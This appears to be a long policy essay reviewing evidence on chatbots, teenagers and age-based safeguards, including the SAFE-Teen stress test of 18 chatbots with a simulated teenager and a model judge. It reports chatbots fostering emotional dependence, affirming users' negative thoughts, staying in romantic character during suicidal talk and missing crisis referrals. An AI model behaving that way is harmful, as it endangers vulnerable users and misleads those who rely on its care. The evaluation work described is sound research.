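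Those who preferred the relational version had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the others. These results fit the arguments both for and against design rules. Supporters can fairly say that the young people most drawn to a warm chatbot would be harmed most by depending on it. Opponents can reply that the same young people may get the most comfort from it, and would be the first to leave for a warmer app if ChatGPT became cold.

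Trials in which people used a chatbot for weeks are rarer. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 participants. Hopkins and colleagues describe it without giving the participants' ages, so it is at best indirect evidence about teenagers. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Whichever they used, those who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it.

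Participants in the randomised trial decided for themselves how long to talk, so a comparison between people who talked a lot and people who talked a little is as open to confounding as an ordinary survey. The result therefore does not prove that chatbots make people lonely. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge this, but they still think the pattern deserves attention.

### Chatbots designed as therapy

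The strongest evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built to deliver treatment. Most use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 SD (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). That is about twice the average benefit in the trials of cutting down on social media. In eight studies of anxiety, the effect was close to zero (0.03 SD).

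The results for depression varied a lot between studies, so some of these chatbots probably help much more than others. Expectancy effects are as much of a problem here as in the social media trials. A programme that takes someone through set exercises is also very different from a general chatbot that discusses whatever the user brings up. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) kept the two apart for this reason in their review of 58 sources, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*. They found the best evidence for short-term relief from therapy chatbots, and only early evidence that companion apps reduce loneliness for long.

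Work on therapy chatbots for young people is at an earlier stage. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) built one on an OpenAI model, but tested it with artificial users and clinical experts rather than depressed teenagers. A law ending all mental health conversations between minors and chatbots, as Torney proposes, could stop such tools before anyone learns whether they work. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting products that have passed a trial.

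### What the lawsuits can establish

The deaths of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine did more than any study to bring about the present rules. Their parents sued. Cases like theirs have an advantage over surveys because there is a written record of the conversations. According to Kim and colleagues, the transcripts in the best-known cases contain intimate, highly affirming language, and sometimes agreement with the user's negative thoughts.

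A record like that can show that a failure happened and how. If a 14-year-old writes that he wants to die and the chatbot stays in character as his girlfriend, the product has failed, whatever happened next. Air accident investigators likewise can find that a bolt sheared without a control group of aircraft, and they recommend a stronger bolt without waiting for a second crash. A single good record can therefore justify fixing the particular fault, such as a safeguard that stops working late in a long conversation.

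A case can't establish whether the teenager would have lived if the chatbot had replied differently. Setzer and Raine each talked to chatbots for months, but they may have done so because they were already in despair. Some replies may have made things worse, and others may have delayed their deaths. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the part chatbots played in such deaths is uncertain and that nobody has established a direct causal link. Garcia settled with Character.AI and Google, so no jury weighed the evidence on this point.

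Cases also can't show how common the harm is. Suppose 1,000 young people in a country die by suicide in a year. If one in five had at some time asked a chatbot for mental health advice, as in the second American survey, about 200 would have had such conversations even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. The true number would be higher, because distressed people are more likely to ask. Lawyers could find many distressing transcripts among those 200. Teenagers whom a chatbot had persuaded to call a helpline would be missing from the lawsuits, because there would be no death to sue over.

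The evidence quoted within each case is also selective. Plaintiffs quote the worst passages, and the company will quote the times when the chatbot recommended help. With the full log, an independent reader could count both and see whether the replies got worse over the months. Courts can order companies to hand over these logs, so the documents uncovered in lawsuits may be more useful to researchers than the verdicts.

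These cases strongly support rules about how a chatbot should respond to someone in danger, whatever their age. They give much weaker support to barring everyone under 18, because they don't show how many minors the service harms and how many it helps.

### What nobody has yet measured

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned minors to use a general chatbot or none, or to use a warm or a plain one for weeks, and then compared their mental health. Such trials are possible with adults. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to a group that only filled in questionnaires. Researchers could also ethically test the ordinary use already happening among teenagers, if they had parents' consent and a plan for emergencies.

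The rate of serious failures is also unknown. OpenAI has reported that more than 1.2 million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Judging the danger to minors would require knowing how many of those people are under 18, how often ChatGPT replied badly, and what the users did afterwards. Simulated conversations can help estimate how often replies are bad, but they can't show what users do afterwards.

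There is almost no direct evidence about the kinds of conversation that the new rules restrict. Nobody has measured what teenagers do after a chatbot refuses to talk about self-harm, whether months of romantic roleplay change how they treat real partners, or how a personal crash-diet plan affects someone who didn't already have an eating disorder.

Results also go out of date quickly. Kim's team wrote its transcripts with GPT-4.5 in April 2025, and companies have since replaced their models several times. As Li and colleagues point out, providers also keep changing a chatbot's instructions, memory and limits, so a year-long study may end with a different product from the one it started with.

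## Whether minors are affected differently from adults

Even if the missing trials were run and showed that chatbots harm some teenagers, justifying an age-specific rule would still require evidence that the same exposure harms minors more than adults, or a reason to give minors more protection even if the harm is equal.

### Harm and a difference in harm

Statisticians call it an *interaction* when the effect of an exposure changes with another factor, such as age. The numbers in this invented example are people per 100 who develop disordered eating within a year.

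| | No crash-diet plan | Crash-diet plan | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Adults | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The plans cause four extra cases of disordered eating per 100 teenagers and four per 100 adults, so the interaction is (10 − 6) − (7 − 3) = 0. Teenagers have more disordered eating than adults with or without a plan. A company that studied only its teenage users would find the four extra cases and could easily mistake them for evidence that teenagers need a separate rule. If only 4 adults in 100 developed disordered eating after getting a plan, the plans would cause one extra case per 100 adults. The interaction would then be 4 − 1 = 3, which would give the age-specific rule some support.

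As with boys and girls in the Melbourne study, whether teenagers or adults are affected more can depend on whether we compare relative risk or the number of extra cases. A plan multiplies the risk by about 1.7 for teenagers and 2.3 for adults, but extra cases are the better guide for a rule because they show how many cases it could prevent. Equal numbers of cases can still have unequal consequences, since an eating disorder at 14 may disrupt growth and schooling in a way that one at 40 can't.

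Hardly any research on digital media tests whether its effects differ between minors and adults. The large surveys of teenagers have no adult comparison group, and the trials leave out minors. Comparing the surveys with the trials doesn't help much, because they also differ in what people used, how long they used it, and how researchers measured the result.

### Are some ages more sensitive?

*Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to compare ages. It used a British household survey of 72,287 people aged 10 to 80, conducted from 2011 to 2018. When people were compared at a single point in time, the link between social media use and life satisfaction was most negative among adolescents. This link differed clearly between girls and boys only from ages 12 to 15.

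The team then followed 17,409 participants aged 10 to 21, using the same kind of model as the Manchester and American studies of within-person change. The table shows how much life satisfaction, on a seven-point scale, changed a year after a participant's use was one step higher than usual. A step might be from less than an hour a day to between one and three hours. Bold marks the estimates that chance alone is unlikely to explain.

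| Age | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| 11 | **−0.11** | −0.05 |
| 12 | **−0.14** | 0.02 |
| 13 | **−0.08** | −0.05 |
| 14 | −0.04 | **−0.10** |
| 15 | 0.01 | **−0.18** |
| 16 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| 17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 18 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 19 | **−0.16** | **−0.16** |
| 20 | −0.06 | 0.02 |

Orben and colleagues describe windows of sensitivity at 11 to 13 for girls, 14 to 15 for boys, and 19 for both. They suggest that puberty might explain the earlier windows, since it starts sooner in girls, and that leaving home might explain the later one. They had no data on puberty or leaving home, so both explanations are guesses.

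All the effects are small, with the largest less than a fifth of a point out of seven. The age limits of the windows are also uncertain. For girls, the estimate at 13 is inside a window and the one at 16 is outside, although they are almost the same (−0.08 and −0.07). A significant result at one age and a non-significant result at another don't show that the two ages differ. The team also tested whether age and sex mattered at all, by comparing models in which the effect could vary with them to models in which it couldn't, and found strong support for variation. That is good evidence that the effect varies with age and sex somewhere between 10 and 21, but it doesn't establish the exact ages.

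These results give little support to a rule that changes at 18. There was no clear effect at 16, 17 or 18, and one of the largest was at 19, when users are legally adults. The survey covered social media use among people over 21 only every third year, so the researchers couldn't run the same analysis on them. We therefore don't know whether a 30-year-old would show a smaller effect than a 12-year-old. Its questions were also about time spent chatting or interacting with friends online, which is very different from talking to a chatbot, and early versions named Bebo and MySpace.

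Later studies only partly agree. Vijayakumar and colleagues found the greatest estimated risks at 12 to 13 in both sexes, which fits the girls' window but not the boys', and they cite several earlier studies that found no difference by age. Steinsbekk, Nesi and Wichstrøm (2023), in *Social media behaviors and symptoms of anxiety and depression*, followed 810 Norwegian children and assessed them at 10, 12, 14 and 16 through clinical interviews with the children and their parents. When children posted, liked or commented more than usual, they did not have more symptoms two years later, at any age or in either sex. Unlike Orben's study, this one counted particular activities instead of hours, and its two-year gap could miss an effect that fades within one.

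Age may also affect what teenagers lose by not using social media. In Orben's data, people aged 16 to 21 who used no social media were less satisfied than light users, but those aged 10 to 15 were not. HealthDay's *Moderate social media use tied to the best well-being outcomes in teens* (2026) describes a study of 100,991 Australian pupils in which the link between social media use and well-being also varied by age and sex. Adelaide University's *Social media sweet spot for Aussie teens* reports that both the heaviest users and non-users in the study had poorer well-being. Reverse causation is an obvious worry, since teenagers with no friends have less reason to use social media.

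Early adolescence is probably a more sensitive time for girls who use social media, but the evidence for boys is inconsistent. However, Orben said in the University of Oxford's *Negative impact of social media affects girls and boys at different ages* that she would not single out "a specific age group we should all be worried about", because individuals differ so much.

### Reasoning matures before self-control

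Companies and advocates more often appeal to research on judgement. Psychologists distinguish "cold" thinking, which people do calmly and with time to spare, from "hot" thinking, which they do when they are upset, excited or under pressure. A 2009 study led by the psychologist Laurence Steinberg tested more than 900 people aged 10 to 30. According to *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*, the study found that logical reasoning and memory matured by 16, while self-control and thinking about the future kept improving into the twenties.

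Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, repeated the work with 5,227 people in 11 countries. They measured cold thinking with tests of memory and verbal fluency. For the other kind, which they call psychosocial maturity, they combined four measures:

- how well participants said they resisted pressure from friends
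- whether they preferred a small reward now to a larger one later
- how quickly they learned to avoid losing cards in a gambling game
- how long they thought before their first move in a puzzle

Cognitive scores levelled off at about 16, and psychosocial scores went on rising past 18.

The second result is weaker than its use in policy debates suggests. Age explained only 9% of the variance in psychosocial maturity, and scores had no clear relationship with age in Jordan or Kenya. *Coming of Age*, Icenogle's 2018 dissertation on the same data, reported that self-control matured no later than reasoning in some countries, and concluded that it was unclear how the findings should inform policy outside the United States. Participants also took the tests individually, in a quiet session at home or school, so the "hot" measures were taken in fairly calm conditions.

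Cohen, Breiner and colleagues (2016), in *When Is an Adolescent an Adult?*, tried to create the emotion in the laboratory. Their 110 participants, aged 13 to 25, lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button when they saw one kind of face, such as a calm one, but not when they saw another. The colour of the screen told them whether they might hear a loud, nasty noise, might win up to $100, or could expect nothing. Under negative emotion, 18-to-21-year-olds performed worse than those over 21. Each age group had only about 35 people, so the finding needs repeating, and waiting for a loud noise isn't much like heartbreak. If the finding holds, the problem continues past 18.

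Some abilities mature before the mid-twenties, the age at which Torney told the Senate the brain fully matures. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four datasets with 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. The tasks measured planning, working memory and the ability to hold back a response. Performance improved quickly from 10 to 15, slowly from 15 to 18, and reached adult levels between 18 and 20.

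### Which kind of thinking does a late-night chat need?

Icenogle and colleagues propose a legal age of perhaps 16 for decisions made without time pressure, strong emotion or coercive influence, and 18 or above for decisions made under those conditions. Teenagers can use a chatbot in either situation.

Suppose a 16-year-old asks ChatGPT whether it is safe to eat 1,000 calories a day. She can reread the answer, look it up elsewhere and ask her mother. This is cold thinking, and on this evidence she can probably weigh the answer about as well as an adult. Now suppose her boyfriend leaves her and she writes to the chatbot from midnight until two. She has no deadline and no friends egging her on, but she is tired and miserable, and the chatbot keeps agreeing that nobody will ever love her. This is much closer to hot thinking, especially if a chatbot can sway teenagers as the encouraging avatar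 did in the risk-taking experiments.

The maturity research therefore supports special care in emotional conversations more than it supports withholding facts, but the evidence is still indirect. Weaker self-control might make a teenager more likely to act on bad advice, but nobody has compared how people of different ages behave during an emotional conversation with a chatbot. Kim and colleagues compared young people only with their own parents, and only on what they thought of two transcripts. The American survey that linked daily AI use to depression found no sign that its youngest adults were more vulnerable, but that group was small.

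### Drawing a line

The usual age limits come from law and custom. Many social media platforms set their minimum age at 13, following an American privacy law about collecting children's data. Most countries set legal adulthood at 18. The United States sets 21 for buying alcohol and a lower age for driving, and Cohen, Bonnie and colleagues (2016) found in *When Does a Juvenile Become an Adult?* that the ages for other purposes vary widely between states. Casey (2019) reported in *Healthy Development as a Human Right* that more than 20 states had no minimum age for the crime of murder. Lawmakers who would hold a 12-year-old responsible for murder can't easily claim that they are following developmental science when they bar a 17-year-old from a chatbot.

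Executive function and psychosocial maturity improve gradually, with no sudden change at any birthday. Even between 10 and 15, when executive function improves fastest, the average gain is only about 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations a year, so scores at neighbouring ages overlap almost completely. The overlap is even greater for psychosocial maturity. If age explains 9% of the variance, and scores follow a bell curve and rise steadily with age, a random 18-year-old will outscore a random 17-year-old only about 52 times in 100, and a 26-year-old will outscore a 16-year-old about 65 times in 100. Some of this overlap comes from measurement error, so real maturity probably tracks age more closely than the scores do.

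Age is some guide to maturity. In *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index*, tests of self-control, risk-taking and emotional processing predicted the ages of 141 children, followed between the ages of 11 and 18, to within about ten months. A company could in principle test maturity directly, but giving every user psychological tests would be far more intrusive than asking for a birthdate.

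Identifying the most sensitive teenagers once and protecting only them would be difficult. *Changing or stable?* compared the effects of social media on the same adolescents in two periods. Those whose well-being suffered most in the first period were barely more likely than others to suffer most in the second (r = 0.11).

Any age cutoff also leaves out vulnerable adults. Suppose a service has one million minors and nine million adults, and that 6% of the minors and 3% of the adults are at serious risk from crash-diet plans. Minors are twice as likely to be at risk, but the service has 60,000 vulnerable minors and 270,000 vulnerable adults. Even if age detection were perfect, a rule for under-18s would miss more than four-fifths of the vulnerable users. This is a strong argument for applying the most important safeguards to everybody.

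If an age limit is necessary, the best age depends on what is being restricted. For time on social media, 16 fits Orben's results slightly better than 18, although a limit of 16 would not cover the effect at 19. *Conceptualizing age‐appropriate social media to support children's digital futures* points out that taking the windows literally would mean different age limits for girls and boys, which would be hard to turn into policy. For emotionally intense companions, the research on self-control would support 18 or even 21. For factual answers, it is hard to justify treating a 16-year-old differently from an adult.

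### Protecting minors without a measured difference

The case for protecting minors can also rest on consent. A 13-year-old's agreement to a crash diet counts for less than an adult's, because she may not understand the risk or be able to resist an offer that appeals to her. Anyone who provides her with a service therefore has a *duty of care*, an obligation to look after her interests even when she asks for something else. On this view, a company could owe teenagers more protection even if chatbots affected them no differently from adults.

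This argument still depends partly on facts about minors. The premise that they understand less than adults is plausible at 13 but weak at 17, if reasoning matures at about 16. The premise that they are less able to resist an appealing offer holds until a later age, so the duty is strongest for products that work on users' feelings, such as romantic companions. A duty of care can also require a chatbot to respond rather than refuse. A teacher who walks away when a pupil mentions suicide has failed in that duty, and so has a chatbot company whose product ends the conversation.

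The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children rights to privacy and to seek information, which limit how far adults can restrict them for their protection. As *Observational research with adolescents* explains, Article 5 ties parents' authority to the child's "evolving capacities", and Article 12 requires adults to give the child's views weight according to age and maturity. Casey argues that healthy development requires opportunities to build skills as well as special protection. A teenager who never has to judge a chatbot's advice will turn 18 without having practised that skill.

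A workable compromise comes from research ethics, where a US national commission advised that "mature minors" could join a study without their parents' permission if it involved no more than minimal risk. By the same reasoning, a 16-year-old should be able to ask a chatbot about contraception or her sexuality without her parents approving it or receiving a record of it. Alerting them when she seems about to kill herself is easier to defend, because the danger is grave and the company discloses much less. The Convention's standard also counts against giving everyone from 13 to 17 the same teen mode, since a 17-year-old has a stronger claim than a 13-year-old to decide for herself.

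## Whether teen modes, age checks and bans work in practice

Whatever age limit a company or government sets, the chatbot may fail to apply the restrictions, the age check may miss minors, and restricted teenagers may move to something worse. Researchers have tested chatbots and their age checks directly, but most of the evidence on how users respond comes from restrictions on social media and pornography.

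### Eighteen chatbots and a simulated teenager

Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, tested how 18 chatbots respond to teenagers in difficulty. The team came from Stanford University and the evaluation company Vals AI. The test worked like this:

1. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, each with an opening message and facts that the teenager might reveal later.
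2. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges and adapted its messages to the chatbot's replies.
3. At set points, the team copied the conversation and gave the teenager a different reaction in each copy. In one copy she might agree to tell a parent, and in another she might refuse. This produced 983 versions.
4. Each chatbot went through the scenarios both without added instructions and with a *teen-aware prompt*. The prompt, which the team based on OpenAI's Under-18 Principles, gave the user's age and told the chatbot to put safety first and avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence.
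5. A second language model, the *judge*, marked the replies as a pass, a partial pass or a failure on whichever of 22 safety criteria applied.

The prompt cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. It helped every chatbot, but with the prompt the best one still failed 7.5% of the time and the worst 43.6%. The results also differed a lot by subject:

| What the chatbot should do | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
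|---|---|---|
| Keep romantic and sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Avoid encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Avoid helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Respond to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Respond to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The prompt worked best where the chatbot only had to stop doing something. A chatbot can follow an instruction not to play a boyfriend without understanding much about the user. But if a boy writes that he has given away his guitar because he won't need it, the chatbot has to recognize that he may be suicidal and ask about it. An instruction to put safety first doesn't give it that skill. This is a weakness for teen modes because the evidence of harm is stronger for careless treatment of suicide than for romance or attachment.

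Even on emotional dependence, part of the improvement came from results moving from a fail to a partial pass. Partial passes rose from 42% to 67%, and fewer than one in five results fully met the criterion with the prompt.

When the teenager pushed back against a limit, the chatbots' failure rate on mental health diagnosis also rose, by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and by 9.9 points with it. A safe first reply is therefore a poor guide to whether later replies will be safe. Of the six earlier tests that Mock and colleagues compare with their own, only two score a whole conversation.

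Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning they write before each reply, which gave the team a clue about why replies failed. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning didn't mention the risk, and 58% of the time when it mentioned the risk but didn't include a plan for everything the criterion required. When the reasoning included both, 14% of replies failed. Some of that gap may arise because obvious risks are easier to handle.

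In a few cases the reasoning included both the risk and a decision to leave out a step, nearly always because the teenager had already refused help. The judge failed 68% of those replies. Some clinicians might fail fewer of them, since a counsellor who repeats the helpline number after every message can also drive a teenager away.

### Reading the failure rates

The 24.9% failure rate comes from scenarios that clinicians designed to be difficult, whereas most teenagers who open ChatGPT want help with homework, so it does not mean that a quarter of teenagers' conversations go wrong. The counting rule also raises the figure, because a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in *any* version of that scenario. If a scenario has three versions and the chatbot has an independent 20% chance of failing each, it will fail at least one 49% of the time. When Mock and colleagues compared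 teenagers who accepted help with those who declined it, they counted the versions separately, and failure rates were 20% to 24% without the prompt and about 13% with it.

The judge makes mistakes too. Ten clinicians checked 30 conversations, and the judge agreed with most of them on 91% of the points where they had a majority view. But most of those points were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 about the quality of a reply, the agreement score was 0.66 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), which is too low to trust any single verdict.

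The comparison between results with and without the prompt is more reliable than either rate alone, because both conditions used the same scenarios, simulated teenager and judge. A judge that was too harsh would have been too harsh on both. The comparison could still mislead if the judge tends to reward replies that merely sound cautious.

Clinicians judged the simulated teenager mostly or very realistic, but no teenagers checked it. A real 14-year-old might give up after one refusal, or type three words and leave. A simulated teenager also can't feel better, call a helpline or open another app, so the test can measure whether replies follow clinical advice but not whether they help anyone. Some of the failures may do little damage. For example, a chatbot that tells a girl she seems to have social anxiety breaks a rule about diagnosis, but nobody has shown that this leaves her worse off.

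Mock and colleagues tested the underlying models with their own prompt. A company's actual teen mode may do better or worse, because it adds filters, parental alerts and instructions that outsiders can't see.

### ChatGPT for Teens before and after

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with a set of teenage prompts in July and early August 2026, then ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after ChatGPT for Teens launched on August 18.

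Some of the protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and romantic relationships, and its answers in a crisis became shorter and more substantial, as the institute's director, Tom Siegel, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). It also would not explain how to lose weight unless the teenager first gave their weight. This is a weak safeguard because people of any weight can have an eating disorder.

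Other protections failed, and the institute found that some had become worse. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made. It also fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five most severe harms. Students could easily leave the study mode their parents had set. The chatbot also still talked like a friend. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to it too much, it replied in part, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

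The sharpest dispute is over parental alerts. The institute set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts with linked parents, discussed suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on them, and received no alerts. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI told NPR that a link between accounts takes several hours to become active and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. Siegel answered that several of the accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts. That is a small sample, so the failure rate is uncertain. But even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links a teenager's account because they are already worried may get no alerts for the first several hours.

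The institute calls the launch a natural experiment but describes no comparison group. If OpenAI changed the underlying model between July and September, the effects of that change would look like effects of the teen mode. The test is therefore better evidence of how the product behaved in the autumn than of what the teen mode changed.

The institute that ran the tests belongs to Common Sense Media, which campaigns for tighter limits on children's use of chatbots, as Torney did before the Senate. The institute takes money from philanthropists and from industry, including makers of some products it rates, and says it has full editorial independence. Its ratings could be too harsh because of the campaigning or too lenient because of the industry funding. The overall rating of "unacceptable" also depends on where the institute sets its pass marks, so the individual results are more useful.

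Those results mostly agree with SAFE-Teen's. The two teams worked separately, and only one tested the finished product. In both tests, chatbots refused sexual roleplay, improved or struggled on friend-like talk, and did badly at recognising or responding to a crisis.

### Finding the minors

A teen mode does nothing for a minor whose account the company treats as an adult's. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts with adult ages and used them for many days. None switched to the teen mode, even when a tester wrote that she was 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. OpenAI's age prediction also draws on signals such as the age of the account, so it might work better on accounts that real teenagers have used for months.

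*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, found the same gap between identifying a user as a child and acting on it. In 1,050 experiments between December 2025 and January 2026, researchers wrote as children of 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match, and then asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. All five companies barred under-13s at the time, except for children using Gemini through a parent-supervised account.

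When the messages gave an age or a school year, the chatbots' estimates were right 93% to 99% of the time. When the messages only hinted at age, for example by asking about a cartoon, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the hints added up. None of the chatbots blocked a child, whatever age it had estimated.

The audit was about young children, so it doesn't show how well a chatbot can tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, which is much harder. It also took place when OpenAI was only starting to introduce age prediction. Companies also have some reason not to act on a single message, since a father might type "I am in the 4th grade" while helping with homework. But the audit shows that part of the problem is the companies' choice not to use information they already had in the conversation.

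Even a good detector makes many mistakes when most users are adults. Its *sensitivity* is the share of minors it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of adults it does not flag. According to the audit, OpenAI and Character.AI have disclosed few details of their systems, so this example uses invented numbers. A service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors, and its detector has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

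| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Put in teen mode | 80,000 | 45,000 |
| Left in the adult version | 20,000 | 855,000 |

The detector misses 20,000 minors and puts 45,000 adults in teen mode. Adults make up 36% of the people in teen mode, even though the detector correctly classifies 19 out of 20 adults. That share would rise to three-quarters if only 2% of accounts belonged to minors.

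A company can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If it flagged accounts on weaker evidence, it might catch 95% of minors but also wrongly flag 20% of adults. It would then miss 5,000 minors and flag 180,000 adults. That many wrongly flagged adults may be acceptable if the rule only removes romantic roleplay until users prove their age. It is much harder to justify if the rule locks people out of an account they use for work.

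Errors in age detection combine with the chatbot's own errors. In SAFE-Teen, chatbots failed on emotional dependence 54% of the time in the adult version and 15% in teen mode. At those rates, if the detector caught 80% of minors, the average failure rate for minors would be 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 54%, or about 23%. If it caught half of them, the rate would be about 35%. For indirect signs of suicide risk, the failure rate was 52% in both versions, so improving the model for everyone would help more than better age checks.

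### Australia's ban after three months

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required ten social media platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram, to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports what happened in the first few months. eSafety, the regulator that enforces the law, surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the start date and again in March and April 2026.

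| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Parent unaware that the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The last row covers only parents whose children had used social media. The children felt they used social media as often as before. Their sleep, self-esteem, distress and general well-being did not change, and they used AI chatbots as often as before.

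The lack of change in well-being is weak evidence against the ban, because so few children stopped using the platforms. About 13 in 100 had an account before the law and none three months later, but ten of those 13 still used the platforms without an account, so only three had stopped. If stopping improved a child's well-being by 0.2 SD, towards the top of what the trials of cutting down suggest, three children in 100 stopping would raise the average by 0.006 SD. The smallest change in average scores that eSafety reported as significant was 0.09 SD, fifteen times as large.

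The companies were responsible for most of the failure. Half of the children who still had an account said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Others had given an age of 16 or over (37%) or said an age check had got their age wrong (18%). Deliberate tricks and help from parents were less common, probably because few children needed them.

The regulator is preparing to enforce the law against the platforms, so a finding that blames them suits it. But Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study and reviewed the report, and its own commentary, the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, interprets the results the same way.

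The most worrying result is the fall in parents' awareness, which appeared only among parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12. Some children may have started to hide what they did, and some parents may have stopped checking because they assumed the law had dealt with the problem. A teen mode could also lead parents to stop checking, if they trust alerts that don't arrive.

eSafety had no comparison group, so other changes between the two surveys could explain some of the results. The first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second took place in term time. eSafety itself gives this as a possible reason why children did more homework, and it could also explain some of the extra messaging.

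*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) tried to solve this problem by comparing teenagers just below the age limit of 16 with those just above it (a *regression discontinuity* design). The two groups differ very little except that the law covers only the younger one, so if the law works, daily use should jump at the sixteenth birthday. The study found no clear jump in a sample of 408 adolescents.

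That result is too imprecise to be very informative. The estimated difference in daily use at 16 was 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. Only 87 participants were close enough to 16 to be included in that analysis. Barnes and colleagues had planned for a sample that could detect a 45-point gap, but a badly enforced law was likely to produce a far smaller one.

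The simple percentages are a little more informative. Daily use of social media fell from 78% to 69% among 14-to-15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the law reduced daily use by about 18 points, a sizeable effect. But the two groups may have been changing at different rates anyway, and daily use among 12-to-13-year-olds hardly moved. More than 86% of the under-16s had still used a restricted platform in the past week.

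### Why so few teenagers left

Lax checks let teenagers stay on social media despite Australia's ban. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) looked at why they wanted to stay. It found that about 25% of Australians aged 14 to 15 were obeying the ban after four months, and only about 5% two months later.

The team's explanation is that each teenager will stay off social media only if enough others do. On average, those surveyed wanted two in three of their peers to stay off before they would do so themselves. Suppose 25 pupils in a year group of 100 stay off at first. Fifteen of them expected at least 30 others to do the same, so they go back. Of the remaining ten, five wanted at least 15 others to stay off, so they go back too. That leaves five pupils off social media, although nobody has changed their mind about it.

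According to a summary of the research by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, teenagers who obeyed the ban also found it harder to keep up with friends and felt more bored. Other teenagers saw them as less popular, so the pupils whom others copy were the least likely to leave. The institute expected fewer teenagers to obey over time, and the later survey found that fewer did. They could have gone back because of these social pressures or because they learnt that the platforms weren't checking, and the surveys can't fully separate the two explanations.

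This suggests a less hopeful view of the collective trap than Haidt and Rausch's. A rule can free teenagers only if nearly everyone obeys it from the start, and if it is weakly enforced, it mostly isolates the few who obey.

Teenagers have less reason to get around restrictions on a chatbot than on a social network, because a chatbot's teen mode doesn't stop them from talking to their friends. But a chatbot is also easier to leave, because a rival works just as well on the first day, whereas a new social network is useless until their friends join.

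### Where people go instead

Age checks on pornography sites offer a closer comparison, because users don't need their friends to follow them. Barnes and colleagues cite figures showing that access to pornography sites in the UK fell by 30% to 50% after the country began enforcing age checks in July 2025. They contrast this with the weak results in Australia.

Part of that fall probably comes from people who still visit the sites but are no longer counted as British because they use VPNs, which hide their location. VPN subscriptions rose sharply after the UK law, in some cases by more than 1,000%. Other people switched to sites that ignored the UK rules. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) reports that these sites gained many British visitors in the first month, and that some users in Louisiana and other American states had made the same kind of switch.

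A fall in visits to a site that checks ages can overstate how many visits have stopped. In a hypothetical example, a site loses 400 of its 1,000 daily visits after it starts checking ages. If 150 of those continue with the user's location hidden and 150 move to sites without checks, only 100 have stopped, a quarter of the apparent fall. The 150 that moved may now involve more extreme material. Traffic figures also combine adults with minors, so they can't show how the law affected 14-year-olds. The two groups may respond differently, because a curious child who doesn't know how to get round a check may give up, while an adult who values his privacy makes the effort to get round it.

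An article in Tech Policy Press predicts the same pattern with chatbots, possibly with worse results. Teenagers could switch to chatbots from foreign companies that regulators can't reach, or run a free model with no safeguards on their own computer. The article is openly sceptical of age-check laws and offers no data to support its prediction about chatbots.

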